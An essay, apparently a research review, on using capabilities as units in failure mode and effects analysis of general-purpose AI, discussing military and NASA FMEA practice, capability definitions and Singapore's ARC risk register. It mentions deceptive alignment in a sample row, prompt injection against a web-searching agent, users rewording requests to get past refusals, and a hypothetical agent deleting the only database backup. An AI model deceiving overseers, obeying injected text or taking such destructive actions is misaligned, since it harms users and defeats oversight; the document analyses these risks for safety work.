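# Capabilities as units of analysis in failure mode and effects analysis of general-purpose AI models

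## How failure mode and effects analysis works, and why it needs a parts list

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a system can fail before it does. An analyst divides the system into units, asks how each unit could fail to do its job, and records the possible causes and effects of each failure. The results go in a table with one row for each failure mode, meaning a specific way a unit can fail. Analysts who also rank the failures by how much they matter call the method failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). Engineers use the method on spacecraft, weapons, cars and air-conditioning plants.

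Some researchers now want to apply the method, or its main idea, to general-purpose AI models. These models, which developers train on broad data, can perform many different tasks, including some that nobody specified. They have no parts list in the ordinary sense. One proposal is to list a model's capabilities instead, meaning roughly the things it can do, and to look for failures capability by capability. Whether this works depends on what the parts list does for an ordinary FMEA.

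Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), known as MIL-STD-1629A. The department has since cancelled the standard, but people still use it. The Department of the Army's *Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (2006), a manual for managers of military facilities, recommends its concepts for all critical systems. Lindsey's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) cites it as an applicable document for missions at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The International Electrotechnical Commission's generic standard, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and processes that include human action.

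### Filling in the table

The analyst first defines the system's purpose, the phase of use the analysis covers, and what counts as failure, in terms of measurable outputs and allowable limits. Block diagrams show which unit feeds which. The analyst also chooses a level of detail, anywhere from the whole system down to a single bearing, and keeps to it throughout.

The analyst then states each unit's function and derives its failure modes from that statement. The Department of Defense supplies a checklist for this step. A unit can operate too early, fail to operate on time, operate intermittently, fail to stop on time, lose its output or deliver a degraded output. The last entry covers "other unique failure conditions". The checklist is useful because it replaces the open question "what could go wrong?" with a handful of questions that an engineer can answer for any unit with a defined output.

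Next, the analyst identifies causes and decides how far back to trace them. A Department of the Army manual gives the example of a bearing that seized because of contamination. The contamination got in through a cracked seal, which cracked because it wasn't replaced at the last maintenance, when there were no replacements in stock. The manual advises stopping at the cracked seal. The analyst also traces effects forward and records them at three levels: the unit itself, the next larger assembly, and the whole system.

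The ratings follow. Lindsey uses scales with a top value of 5 for how likely the failure is, how severe its worst consequence would be, and how poor the chances are of detecting or preventing it. The detection scale runs backwards compared with what a newcomer might expect: 5 means that nobody will catch the failure and 1 means that someone certainly will. Multiplying the ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN):

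RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Take a shut-off valve on the pipe that fills a building's water tank. The entries below are illustrative, with ratings on Lindsey's scales.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Shut-off valve on the filling pipe |
| Function | Stops the flow when the tank is full |
| Failure mode | Does not close on command |
| Causes | Grit on the valve seat; broken return spring; lost control signal |
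| Local effect | Water keeps passing through the valve |
| Next-level effect | The tank overflows |
| End effect | Water reaches the electrical room and ruins the switchgear |
| Severity | 4 (major property damage) |
| Occurrence | 2 (a chance of between 2% and 15% over the service period) |
| Detection | 3 (an overflow alarm, which staff may or may not hear in time) |
| RPN | 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, out of a possible 125 |
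| Action | Connect the level sensor to the pump, so that a full tank cuts the supply |

The new connection makes it more likely that the flow will stop before the flood, so the detection rating might fall to 2 and the RPN to 16. Lowering the detection rating to 1 would give an RPN of 8, but Lindsey uses this combination (severity 4, occurrence 2, detection 1) as an example of a contradictory row. If someone is certain to catch the failure and prevent or mitigate it, it cannot also have a fair chance of doing major damage, so the analyst must change one of the ratings.

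The RPN is a product of ranks, so it does not measure risk in any physical unit. A failure with severity 2 and occurrence 4 would also score 24 with the same detection rating, even though a frequent nuisance and an occasional flood are different problems. Analysts use the RPN to decide the order of repairs. The 2018 edition of the IEC standard added alternative ways to calculate it and a method based on a criticality matrix.

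### Parts or functions

The valve row belongs to a component FMEA, which the military standard calls the hardware approach. The analyst lists physical items from drawings and a bill of materials, usually working up from the smallest, whereas in a functional FMEA the analyst lists what the system has to do, usually working down from the top level. The Department of Defense recommends the functional approach when engineers cannot uniquely identify the hardware items, or when the system is too complex for them to start from its parts.

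The Department of the Army analyzes the same pump by function and by hardware. As a function, the pump can fail to transport water, transport too much or transport too little. As hardware, it can fail to start, fail to run or run in a degraded state, because of open motor windings, a broken coupling, a worn impeller or a leaking seal. A functional FMEA can be done earlier, since a designer knows that a building needs cooling water long before anyone picks a pump. It is also coarser, because a failed component appears only as the cause of a lost function and gets no row of its own.

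The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance also suggests a similar form for reviewing an operation, with columns for the operation, the deviation from it, the consequence and the correcting action. So the unit of analysis, the kind of thing that gets its own rows, need not be a physical part. But each of these variants uses an inventory that someone has already written. Component FMEA takes it from the bill of materials, and functional FMEA takes it from the specification.

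### The completeness argument

Anyone can brainstorm a list of things that might go wrong. What FMEA adds is a reason to believe that the list is finished. Suppose that every failure of the system begins as a failure of some unit, with the connections between parts counting as units too. If the list of units is complete, and the list of failure modes for each unit is complete, then every single failure has a row. A system with *n* units, of which unit *i* can fail in *mᵢ* ways, needs *m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ* rows, and an auditor can check the table against the drawings to see whether any are missing. This is the basis for what safety engineers need from the exercise, a completeness claim: the claim that hazard identification has missed nothing important within a stated scope. (A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm.)

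The two lists do not have equally good support. The list of units is the stronger one, because someone designed the parts, drew them and paid for them. The list of failure modes rests on the checklist and on experience. For common equipment the experience is considerable, and it lets the analyst replace the RPN with a calculation:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the item's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that occur in a given mode, β is the probability that the mode leads to the stated effect, and t is the operating time. The Department of the Army gives the example of a centrifugal pump with 12.058 failures per million hours. In published records, 29% of pump failures are "no output" and 71% are "degraded". With β set to 1 and t to one hour, the criticality numbers are 3.5 and 8.56 per million. The shares for an item must add up to one if the analyst has considered every mode,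 but a sum of one is only weak evidence that the list of modes is complete. The shares divide up observed failures, so they will add up to one even if the pump can fail in a way that nobody has yet seen.

The stated scope also matters. Lindsey's ground rules exclude sabotage and misuse, which is reasonable for a satellite. The Department of Defense requires a list of every item left out of the analysis, with a reason for each, and its standard does not apply to software.

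FMEA covers failures one at a time. The military standard requires the analyst to treat each failure as the only one in the system, and Lindsey makes this assumption the first of her ground rules. Without it the table would be unmanageable, because 200 rows yield 19,900 pairs and even more triples. The rule has exceptions. If an operator has no way to notice a failure, the Department of Defense requires the analyst to consider what a second failure would do. The same applies to safety devices, whose failure does no harm until the event they guard against also happens. Lindsey allows one failure mode to appear as the cause of another, and adds a separate table for common causes, such as vibration or contamination that damages several units together. For more complex cases, engineers use other tools, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations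 of failures that could produce it. The completeness argument therefore implies a row for every individual failure, but not for every combination of failures.

### Why a neural network has no parts list

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare an AI system with a power grid. An engineer can draw a grid's generators, lines, transformers and breakers, trace how they connect, and combine their failure rates mathematically. Something similar is possible for ordinary software with well-defined modules. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that it isn't possible for modern AI systems because nobody can easily break them into smaller mechanistic subcomponents, despite work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks.

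A neural network has components in a trivial sense, since its developers can list every layer and every weight (the numbers that training adjusts). But no engineer gave any weight a function. Training sets all the weights together, and a single skill typically draws on a great many of them. The procedure stalls when an analyst enters a weight in the first column, because there is no function to enter in the second. Without a function, the analyst can't say what would count as a failure. The Department of Defense's checklist doesn't help, because a weight has no prescribed time to start or stop.

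Wisakanto and colleagues add that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) or a new release can rewrite the decision procedures inside such a system, so failure rates measured on one version may not carry over to the next. They argue all this by comparison with other engineered systems and did not test it experimentally. The argument rests on what engineers can do at present, and better interpretability tools could weaken it. For now it seems right, and it rules out a component FMEA of the model itself.

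Engineers use functional FMEA when they cannot identify a system's parts, but it is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model because analysts take the functions from a specification. A pump's specification, for example, states the flow it must deliver. Nobody writes a comparable document for a general-purpose model, which drafts contracts and debugs code even though nobody assigned it those tasks.

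Several authors have kept the FMEA format but put something else in the first column. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample row in which the component is the model's "alignment mechanism", for example reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards outputs people rate highly. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is harmful, unprompted action. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and detection as extremely low. The row is well formed, but its component is a step in producing the model, closer to a factory process than to a part of the finished product, and naming it does not help the analyst identify the other components.

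*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that sorts failures by where they originate: data, models, tools, operating environments, human and organisational processes, adversarial conditions and governance. This suits a company that has built a product around a model and wants to know what happens when a tool times out or an escalation path is unclear. However, it treats the model as a single entry and lists hallucination, miscalibration and unsound reasoning together under it. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) analyses the application as a whole and describes fifteen failure modes, including drift in multi-step reasoning, incorrect use of tools and changes in behaviour between versions. These are useful to watch for, but a catalogue of failure modes that isn't based on a list of units cannot support the completeness argument, because readers cannot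 tell whether any modes are missing.

The gap affects safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Part of the argument is that the developers have identified the hazards they need to control, and for a conventional machine an FMEA can supply much of the evidence for this claim.

Wisakanto and colleagues propose starting the search for hazards from "aspects" of the AI system, prominently its capabilities, but also its domain knowledge and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods from nuclear power and aerospace that includes failure mode analysis. They describe the search as a systematic sampling of hazards, which is less than a complete list of failures. Applied to FMEA, their idea makes capabilities the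 units of analysis. "Writes computer code" takes the place of the valve, and the analyst asks how that capability could fail or do harm, what would cause it and what would follow. The result is much like a functional FMEA, except that engineers decide what a pump is for before they build it, while the developers of a general-purpose model find out much of what it can do only after they have trained it.

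## What counts as a capability, and what counts as its failure

Researchers use the word "capability" for different things, so two analysts who both put "writes computer code" in the first column can still end up with different tables. A retailer might run an assistant built on a general-purpose model. The assistant can read customer emails, query the sales database and run Python scripts, but it cannot access the web. An analyst could list those three permissions, or she could list everything the underlying model has learned to do, including writing poems and explaining chemistry.

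### Permissions or competences

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework for organisations that deploy agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. The framework defines capabilities as the actions a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has access to, such as running code or searching the internet. It lists thirteen capabilities, of which three are cognitive (planning, delegating to other agents, choosing tools), seven concern interaction (from conversation to business transactions), and three are operational (running code, managing files and data, managing systems). A capability in this sense is a granted action, something the system is equipped and permitted to do. The retailer's assistant therefore gets a row for code execution but none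 for internet access, and the code execution row would be removed if an administrator withdrew the permission to run scripts.

The International AI Safety Report of 2025, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "capability" to mean the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. This is a model ability, acquired in training. Under this definition, the retailer's table would have rows for writing Python, summarising complaints and persuading people, each with a level of competence. The Python row would stay even if the model lost permission to run scripts, because it could still write a script in a reply for the reader to run.

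*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the set of targets a system can reach within given work budgets and limits on its input. A model that finds a software flaw in a thousand attempts may not find it in ten, so an analyst who follows this definition has to include the budget in the row for that capability. If a hint in the prompt reduces the work needed, the paper counts it as assistance on that occasion, not as a lasting gain for the system.

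Philosophers have traditionally analysed abilities with a conditional: a person can swim if she would swim if she tried. It isn't obvious that a model tries to do anything, so philosophers who apply the idea to machine learning need a substitute for trying. One substitute is to ask whether the best explanation of an output is that the model was directed at the task. Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything gets the sum right but fails this test. On this account, a model has an ability if there are some conditions, such as a particular prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is directed at the task, even if nobody has found those conditions yet. The table would therefore need rows for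 abilities that no user has ever seen.

Some entries in the ARC list don't fit its own definition. An administrator can grant access to a payment system but not "natural language communication", which Khoo and colleagues describe as conversing fluently and meaningfully. That is an ability of the model, as is most of what they mean by planning.

### Tasks, knowledge, propensities and affordances

Tasks resemble capabilities but don't belong in the same column of an FMEA table. A task is a piece of work with a goal, such as answering a retailer's customer who wants a refund. It draws on several abilities (reading, arithmetic, tact), each of which serves many other tasks. Researchers test models on tasks and infer abilities from the results. A table of tasks is a legitimate FMEA of the retailer's operation, but it covers only the work the retailer has thought of.

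Knowledge is harder to separate from capabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues define capabilities as abilities to perform specific tasks or functions, and they put domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or human psychology, in its own category. This affects how hazards are classified. They place AI-written spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim) under knowledge of psychology, but another analyst might put it under writing or persuasion. Their examples of where a risk can start include coding knowledge, so even "writes computer code" may belong to both categories.

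A propensity is how readily a model uses an ability in a given way. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users often get around the refusals by rewording the request, which suggests that the training changed the propensity and left the ability in place. In an FMEA, the ability still needs its own row, and propensity belongs in the occurrence rating. The case would be harder if no prompt could ever get a malicious program out of the model. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but for safety purposes the ability would be gone. An analyst could then delete the row, but only with evidence that no such prompt exists, which a finite set of failed attempts can't provide.

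Authors differ on what counts as a capability and what counts as an affordance, which belongs to the system's surroundings. Khoo and colleagues treat a system's components and design, including its tools and access controls, as affordances, and treat executing code with them as a capability. Wisakanto and colleagues count privileged system access as an affordance and reserve "capability" for what the AI system itself can do. Much of what has its own row in Khoo and colleagues' ARC table would therefore appear in Wisakanto and colleagues' table as a circumstance that makes an item in another row more dangerous.

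Whether a system has a capability also depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. If the retailer adds a filter that blocks every malicious script before anyone sees it, the model can still write such scripts, but the product can't deliver them. The analyst therefore has to say whether she is describing the model or the product.

### Four conditions for a row

An engineer can build an FMEA on pumps and valves because they meet four conditions:

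1. The analyst can identify the unit, so that two people with the same evidence would agree whether the system has it.
2. The unit has a specified function, which settles what counts as a failure.
3. When something goes wrong, the analyst can attribute the failure to that unit and not to its neighbours.
4. The list of units can be closed, so that at some point there are no more to add.

Granted actions are fairly easy to identify, because an auditor can read the configuration files to see which tools the assistant has and which accounts it can use. The main difficulty is that some permissions include others. A script that can open a network connection gives the assistant web access, regardless of its browsing settings.

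We infer a model's abilities from tests, which can mislead in both directions. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. An unsound test can credit the model with an ability it lacks, for instance when the answers were in its training data. An incomplete test can hide an ability, for instance when the grader rejects a correct program over its formatting. Even a sound and complete test shows only what the model did under one set of conditions, so an ability can also stay hidden through weak elicitation, which means too little work on prompts or fine-tuning to bring it out. A hidden ability is usually the more serious error for hazard analysis, because its row is then missing from the analysis.

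The functions of granted actions are only partly specified. A database tool's documentation states what each command does, so an engineer can tell when the tool has malfunctioned. But the documentation doesn't cover the decision to use it. If the assistant deletes the wrong customer's records, the delete command has still worked as specified. The analyst also needs a statement of when the assistant should delete records, which the retailer has to write.

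Model abilities come without a specification, but engineers could write one after training. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating capabilities as fine-grained specifications of how a model should behave. This reverses the usual meaning, because a capability becomes something engineers require of a model, whether or not the model can do it. These specifications would provide the second column of an FMEA. They would cover only the behaviours engineers had thought to specify, so the approach suits a model with a known job better than one whose uses nobody has listed.

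Granted actions can be listed completely because an administrator granted each one. But a single entry may allow an open-ended range of actions. Permission to run code, for example, allows anything that code can do on that machine, and permission to control a mouse and keyboard is similarly broad.

A list of learned abilities can be complete only relative to a fixed vocabulary for describing them. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) proves a completeness result for planning agents, which choose sequences of actions to reach a goal. The analyst describes the agent's world with a set of predicates, statements such as "the door is open" that are either true or false. As the number of observed runs goes to infinity, the probability of discovering every capability expressible in those predicates is 1. The proof assumes that the predicates can express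 a deterministic high-level model of the agent, and that a condition on how states connect is met. If no predicate mentions the window, the analyst will never discover that the agent can leave through it. General-purpose models have no agreed vocabulary of this kind.

### Which capability failed?

Attribution is the condition with the most direct evidence. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith et al., 2026) tested AI agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. An agent runs experiments for up to sixteen rounds, then submits an explanation and a Python program that predicts how particles will move. The researchers examined the two strongest agents on eleven worlds, five times each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 missed the accuracy threshold in 30 of its 55 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 20 of its 55.

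To find out why runs failed, the researchers listed seven capabilities in advance. Opus 4.7 then summarised the transcript of each failed run and assigned the run to the one capability whose absence could most plausibly have changed the outcome.

| Missing capability | Opus 4.7 (runs) | GPT-5.5 (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Handling close approaches between particles in the numerical calculation | 2 | 8 |
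| Designing experiments that separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Writing code that matches the stated reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Telling a real effect from measurement noise | 4 | 0 |
| Acting on signals from the parameter-fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Knowing when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

Wiemann and colleagues assign each failure one primary capability, which appears to give an FMEA the data it needs, with one cause per failure and different profiles for different systems. They warn, however, that this forces a choice when two capabilities are implicated, and that the counts don't mean the other capabilities played no part. Their examples show that this could matter often. In a world with ten hidden sources of force, Opus 4.7 measured a 6.7-fold excess in acceleration over what the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Wiemann and colleagues use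 the run to illustrate trouble telling effects from noise. But no system proposed hidden sources in any run in that world, so the run is equally an example of failing to consider the right kind of law.

In another world, the agent had the right form for the law but left out a constant when it wrote the program. The later fit distorted a different parameter to compensate, changing it from 0.5 to 0.275. The researchers give this as an example of code that doesn't match the reasoning. They also appear to use the same run as an example of ignoring the fitting tool, because the agent submitted its law without checking the refit.

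The sample is small, and the model that sorted the failures was also one of the two under study. Wiemann and colleagues released the output for every run so that others can check or redo the categories. A better classifier would fix some errors, but it would still have to choose between capabilities when both were missing. A mechanic who finds a worn seal and a cracked impeller in a failed pump can inspect both, replace one and run the pump again. But nobody can give a model a better sense of noise and leave everything else unchanged.

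Statistical estimates have a related problem. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) infers each system's level on eight capability dimensions from its test results, with an uncertainty for each estimate. The inference requires an assumption about how abilities combine, such as whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another or the weakest one sets the limit. In a check on simulated agents with known capability levels, the average error for one dimension, information integration and control, was 0.42 on a logarithmic scale when abilities fully compensated for each other and 0.26 at the setting closest to a weakest-link rule. How well anyone can trace performance to one ability therefore depends partly on how abilities combine in real models, which isn't known in advance.

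Attribution is easier for granted actions because the system can log every command. The log records the action, but not necessarily its cause. When an agent follows instructions planted by a malicious website, Khoo and colleagues attribute the risk to internet access. One could equally blame the model for treating text on a web page as a command. The ARC attribution is still useful to an administrator because she can block that route of attack by removing internet access, but she cannot repair the model.

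### Harm from failure and harm from success

In a classical FMEA, harm begins when a unit fails to do its job, as when a tank overflows because a valve did not close. A capability can cause harm in this way, for example when a model summarises a medical record and leaves out an allergy. It can also cause harm by working well, as when a model writes a persuasive message for a fraudster.

Wisakanto and colleagues call these incompetence-based hazards, which come from a system's limitations or errors, and competence-based hazards, which arise when a system succeeds at something people don't want. The illustrative entries below show one of each for the same capability, writing computer code.

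| Column | Incompetence-based row | Competence-based row |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Writes a program that does what the user asked | Writes a program that does what the user asked |
| What goes wrong | A refund script puts the decimal point in the wrong place | A script collects passwords through a fake login page |
| Cause | The model misread the format of the price field | A criminal asked for it and the model did not refuse |
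| Effect | The retailer pays out the wrong sums | The criminal takes over customers' accounts |
| Did the capability perform its function? | No | Yes |
| Check that might catch it | A trial run on past refunds | A review of what the program is for |
| Effect of a more capable model | Fewer faulty scripts | Scripts that are harder to detect |

The analyst can derive the incompetence-based row from the function in the usual way, by asking how the program could fail to do what the user asked. She can't derive the competence-based row this way, because nothing failed. She has to ask what someone could achieve with working code, and the function column doesn't limit the answers. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that standard measures such as accuracy and robustness readily quantify certain failures of competence, whereas harmful success is harder to predict because it can't be tested against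 a specification. They also expect harmful success to cause the larger harms. This is a judgement about future systems that they don't support with measurements, but it is reason enough to include the competence-based rows.

The last line of the table creates a problem for the ratings. Improving a valve generally makes its failure modes less likely. Improving a model's coding should likewise lower the occurrence rating of the refund error, but it may raise the severity of the password theft. A single score for the capability would hide these opposite changes.

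An analyst could keep the classical form, and count the password script as a failure, by rewriting the function as "writes programs that do what the user asked and cause no harm". Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that one can describe every harm as a flaw in specification or design, but they keep the distinction because it helps assessors find hazards. They seem right. The rewritten function is correct, but it doesn't specify which harms to look for, and the analysis is meant to find them. Ground rules that exclude misuse, like those Lindsey uses for satellites, would also remove many of the competence-based rows from the table.

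Some hazards need both kinds of entry. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a system that plans well but understands the side effects of its plans poorly. Suppose the retailer's assistant has to free disk space and writes a fast, correct script that deletes the only backup of the sales database. The deletion was thorough because the assistant codes well, and harmful because it has poor judgement about backups, so a row for either one alone would explain only part of the hazard.

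### One row or fifty

An analyst could treat "writes computer code" as one unit or many. Combining five programming languages with ten activities, such as writing new code, debugging, reviewing and translating between languages, already gives fifty rows. A pump can also have one row or several, but its divisions follow parts that somebody designed, while the analyst chooses how to divide coding.

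Khoo and colleagues argue for defining capabilities broadly, because separate controls for every tool would be too granular and would soon be out of date. Several search tools do much the same thing, and a single GitHub tool can both submit code and read proposed changes. The researchers therefore treat writing, executing and debugging code in any language as one capability. This keeps the table short but makes the failure modes vague. "Produces faulty code" covers both a broken web page and a corrupted payroll, which need different precautions.

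Finer rows allow more specific failure modes, but they also create more combinations to examine. Fifty rows form 1,225 possible pairs. Finer rows are also more likely to overlap. A model that misunderstands recursion, the technique of having a function call itself, will make the same mistake in Python and in Java. If the two languages have separate rows, an analyst who counts the mistake twice will overstate the risk, and one who treats the rows as independent will underestimate how often both fail together.

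The choice of units can also change the conclusions. Wiemann and colleagues sorted their 50 failed runs a second time, by the stage of reasoning at which each failure occurred. In the first sorting, by seven capabilities, five of Opus 4.7's failures and none of GPT-5.5's were failures to write code that matched the reasoning. In the second, "execution", which they define as the right reasoning with code that did not implement it, accounted for eight failures by each model. The results probably differ because GPT-5.5's trouble with close approaches had its own category in the first sorting and fell under execution in the second. A reader who saw only the first sorting could conclude that only Opus 4.7 has a problem turning ideas into code, while the second suggests that both models do.

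Wisakanto and colleagues handle granularity with a five-level hierarchy, from broad categories such as capabilities down to individual hazards. They aim for comprehensive coverage at the top three levels and treat the entries at the bottom two as illustrations for assessors to supplement. They deliberately let categories overlap, so that a hazard missed under one heading may be found under another. This is sensible for finding hazards, but it would lead to double counting in a table whose rows someone intends to count or add up.

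A workable rule is to split a row when its parts have different failure modes, effects or controls. The rule gives fairly clear answers for granted actions. An administrator can allow the assistant to read the sales database without allowing it to write to it, so reading and writing deserve separate rows. Model abilities rarely have separate controls. Nobody can remove a model's skill at writing password-stealing scripts and be sure of leaving its skill at writing login pages intact, so the rule helps the analyst much less in deciding where one ability ends and the next begins.

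## From a list of capabilities to a table of failure modes

In 2025 a team at GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, published the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC), a full procedure that starts with a list of an agent's capabilities and ends with a list of safeguards. ARC defines a capability as an action the system can take with its tools. The framework is dated July 2025 on its website, and Khoo and colleagues described it in a paper that December. The team wrote the framework for organisations that run many agents and can't carry out a custom risk assessment for each one.

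ARC closely resembles an FMEA, although Khoo and colleagues don't call it one. It lists units, the ways each can go wrong, effects, ratings and corrective actions. Besides capabilities, the units include the four components of a single agent (the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory) and three aspects of the system's design (how the agents work together, who may access what, and how operators monitor the system).

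### Building the register

The developer first declares which of ARC's 13 capabilities the system has. Besides the three cognitive and three operational capabilities described earlier, there are seven interaction capabilities, which are conversation, handling images and sound, sending official communications without human review, making business transactions, searching the internet, operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and using other programmatic interfaces. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* explains that the list describes the whole system, so if one agent out of six can search the web, the system has that capability.

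The next step is to ask how each unit could fail. Khoo and colleagues distinguish three classes of failure, which they call "failure modes". In an agent failure, the agent performs poorly, behaves unreliably or pursues the wrong aim. In external manipulation, someone tricks the agent into departing from its intended behaviour. In a tool or resource malfunction, something the agent uses breaks, proves inadequate or comes under an attacker's control. These classes are much broader than the failure modes in an ordinary FMEA and are more like categories of causes.

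The effects come next. The paper calls them "hazards" and sorts them into nine categories. Four concern security: data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access. The other five concern safety: illegal activities (including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, other inappropriate content, harm to users, and misrepresentation.

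Every risk in the register must start from a unit, involve a failure class and lead to at least one hazard category. The 20 units, 3 failure classes and 9 hazard categories give 540 possible combinations. Many make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* and the register in the December paper each contain 46 risks and 88 controls. Of the 46 risks, 18 belong to components and design and 28 to capabilities.

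One of the paper's two hypothetical systems, called Researcher, takes a question from a user, plans the research, searches the web and writes a report. The table below uses the columns of an FMEA to describe one of Researcher's risks, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

| FMEA column | ARC equivalent | Entry for Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Element | Internet and search access |
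| Function | None, apart from the definition of the capability | – |
| Failure mode | Risk statement | Opens the agent to prompt injection from malicious websites |
| Cause | Failure class | External manipulation |
| Effect | Hazard category | All nine |
| Severity | Impact, from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Occurrence | Likelihood, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Detection | None | – |
| Priority | Relevance threshold (a minimum for each rating) | Relevant, since the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood |
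| Action | Controls | Filters that look for injected instructions; removing unsafe characters from web content; a structured search service in place of copying whole pages |

The "all nine" entry doesn't show how much damage an attack could do. An analyst following the military standard would trace the effect outward from the unit to the system. In the same example, Khoo and colleagues say that Researcher has no privileged actions, restricted resources or sensitive data. A planted instruction could therefore distort the report or make it offensive, but there would be little for an attacker to steal. An agent with access to payroll would get the same entry, although the attack could do far more damage.

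The lack of a detection rating is also a problem. Khoo and colleagues rate poor alignment of Researcher's model as low impact because a person checks the output, but they rate unqualified medical, financial or legal advice as high impact because users are likely to trust the output. Both could be true of different users or different errors. A detection column would require the analyst to say which errors users are likely to catch. ARC treats monitoring as part of the system's design and gives it two risks of its own, slow detection of failures and missing records of decisions. This avoids repeating those risks for every capability, but it also lets an obvious failure and an invisible one get the same priority.

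The controls have three levels. Teams must adopt level 0 controls as written and should adopt or adapt level 1 controls. Level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. For an agent that might delete files, the register includes keeping recoverable versions of stored files (level 0) and getting human approval for destructive changes (level 1). Some controls address several risks, such as requiring a person to approve high-impact actions, which helps with both unreliable models and unsafe plans.

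### Two systems and their thresholds

The paper's other hypothetical system, Vibe Coder, builds web apps for people who don't program. A user describes an app, and the system writes the code, runs it and puts the result on a test server. Khoo and colleagues report the following figures for the two systems. The last two rows come from counting the entries in their register and in their detailed scoring of Researcher.

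| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact and likelihood | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Risks that meet both minimums | 10 (26%) | 25 (52%) |
| Controls for those risks | 17 | Not stated |
| Applicable risks, counted from the 46-risk register | 28 | 37 |
| Risks kept in the detailed scoring | 9 of 28 rows | Not published |

The figures in the paper's text don't match its register. The ten risks kept for Researcher include numbers 53 and 54, but the register ends at 46. Another of the ten, number 36, now refers to prompt injection through computer use, which is not one of Researcher's capabilities. The text probably describes an earlier, longer version of the register. The detailed scoring also has small errors. It omits one applicable risk, runaway feedback between agents, and scores another, missing records of decisions,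 twice, with an impact of 1 the first time and 2 the second. The version that Khoo and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the old figures and refers readers to the website for the register. These discrepancies don't undermine the method, but an auditor could not reproduce the paper's main figures.

In the current register, Researcher has the 18 rows for components and design that every agent shares, plus 10 for its capabilities. Vibe Coder has the same 18 plus 19 for its capabilities. Capabilities therefore supply about a third of Researcher's table and half of Vibe Coder's. In the detailed scoring of Researcher, 6 of the 10 capability rows pass the threshold, compared with 3 of the 18 shared rows, so capabilities supply two-thirds of the rows that pass. This supports using capabilities as units of analysis, at least for telling one agent's main risks from another's.

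However, the number of rows is a poor guide to how dangerous a capability is. In the register, conversation and media generation share six risks, including hateful content, invented facts and copyright infringement. Code execution has two, bad code and insecure or malicious code. A chatbot that can only talk would therefore get three times as many capability rows as a system that can only run programs. Khoo and colleagues say that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. That may be true of two otherwise similar systems, but the number of rows also depends on how finely someone has divided each capability.

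Vibe Coder ends up with 15 more relevant risks than Researcher. Khoo and colleagues attribute this partly to its larger number of applicable risks and partly to its lower threshold, which reflects a more cautious company. If Vibe Coder's risks had passed at Researcher's rate, about 13 would have been relevant (48 × 10/38). The larger number of applicable risks accounts for roughly 3 of the 15, and the higher pass rate accounts for the other 12, though that rate could come from a lower threshold or from higher scores.

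The detailed scores suggest that Vibe Coder's lower threshold may have had little effect. None of Researcher's rows has a likelihood of exactly 3 and an impact of 3 or more, so the lower threshold would keep the same nine rows. The paper gives scores for only one of Vibe Coder's risks, deleting or overwriting databases and files, which has an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 and passes either threshold. The lower threshold may have added some of the other 24 risks, but the published scores don't show whether it did.

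Larger changes to the threshold would matter more. Researcher would keep 15 rows with a minimum of 2 on both scales, but only four with a minimum likelihood of 5. An organisation chooses the threshold according to its appetite for risk, which is reasonable for deciding where to focus effort. However, the number of "relevant" risks then partly measures the organisation's caution, so two companies can't use it to compare their agents.

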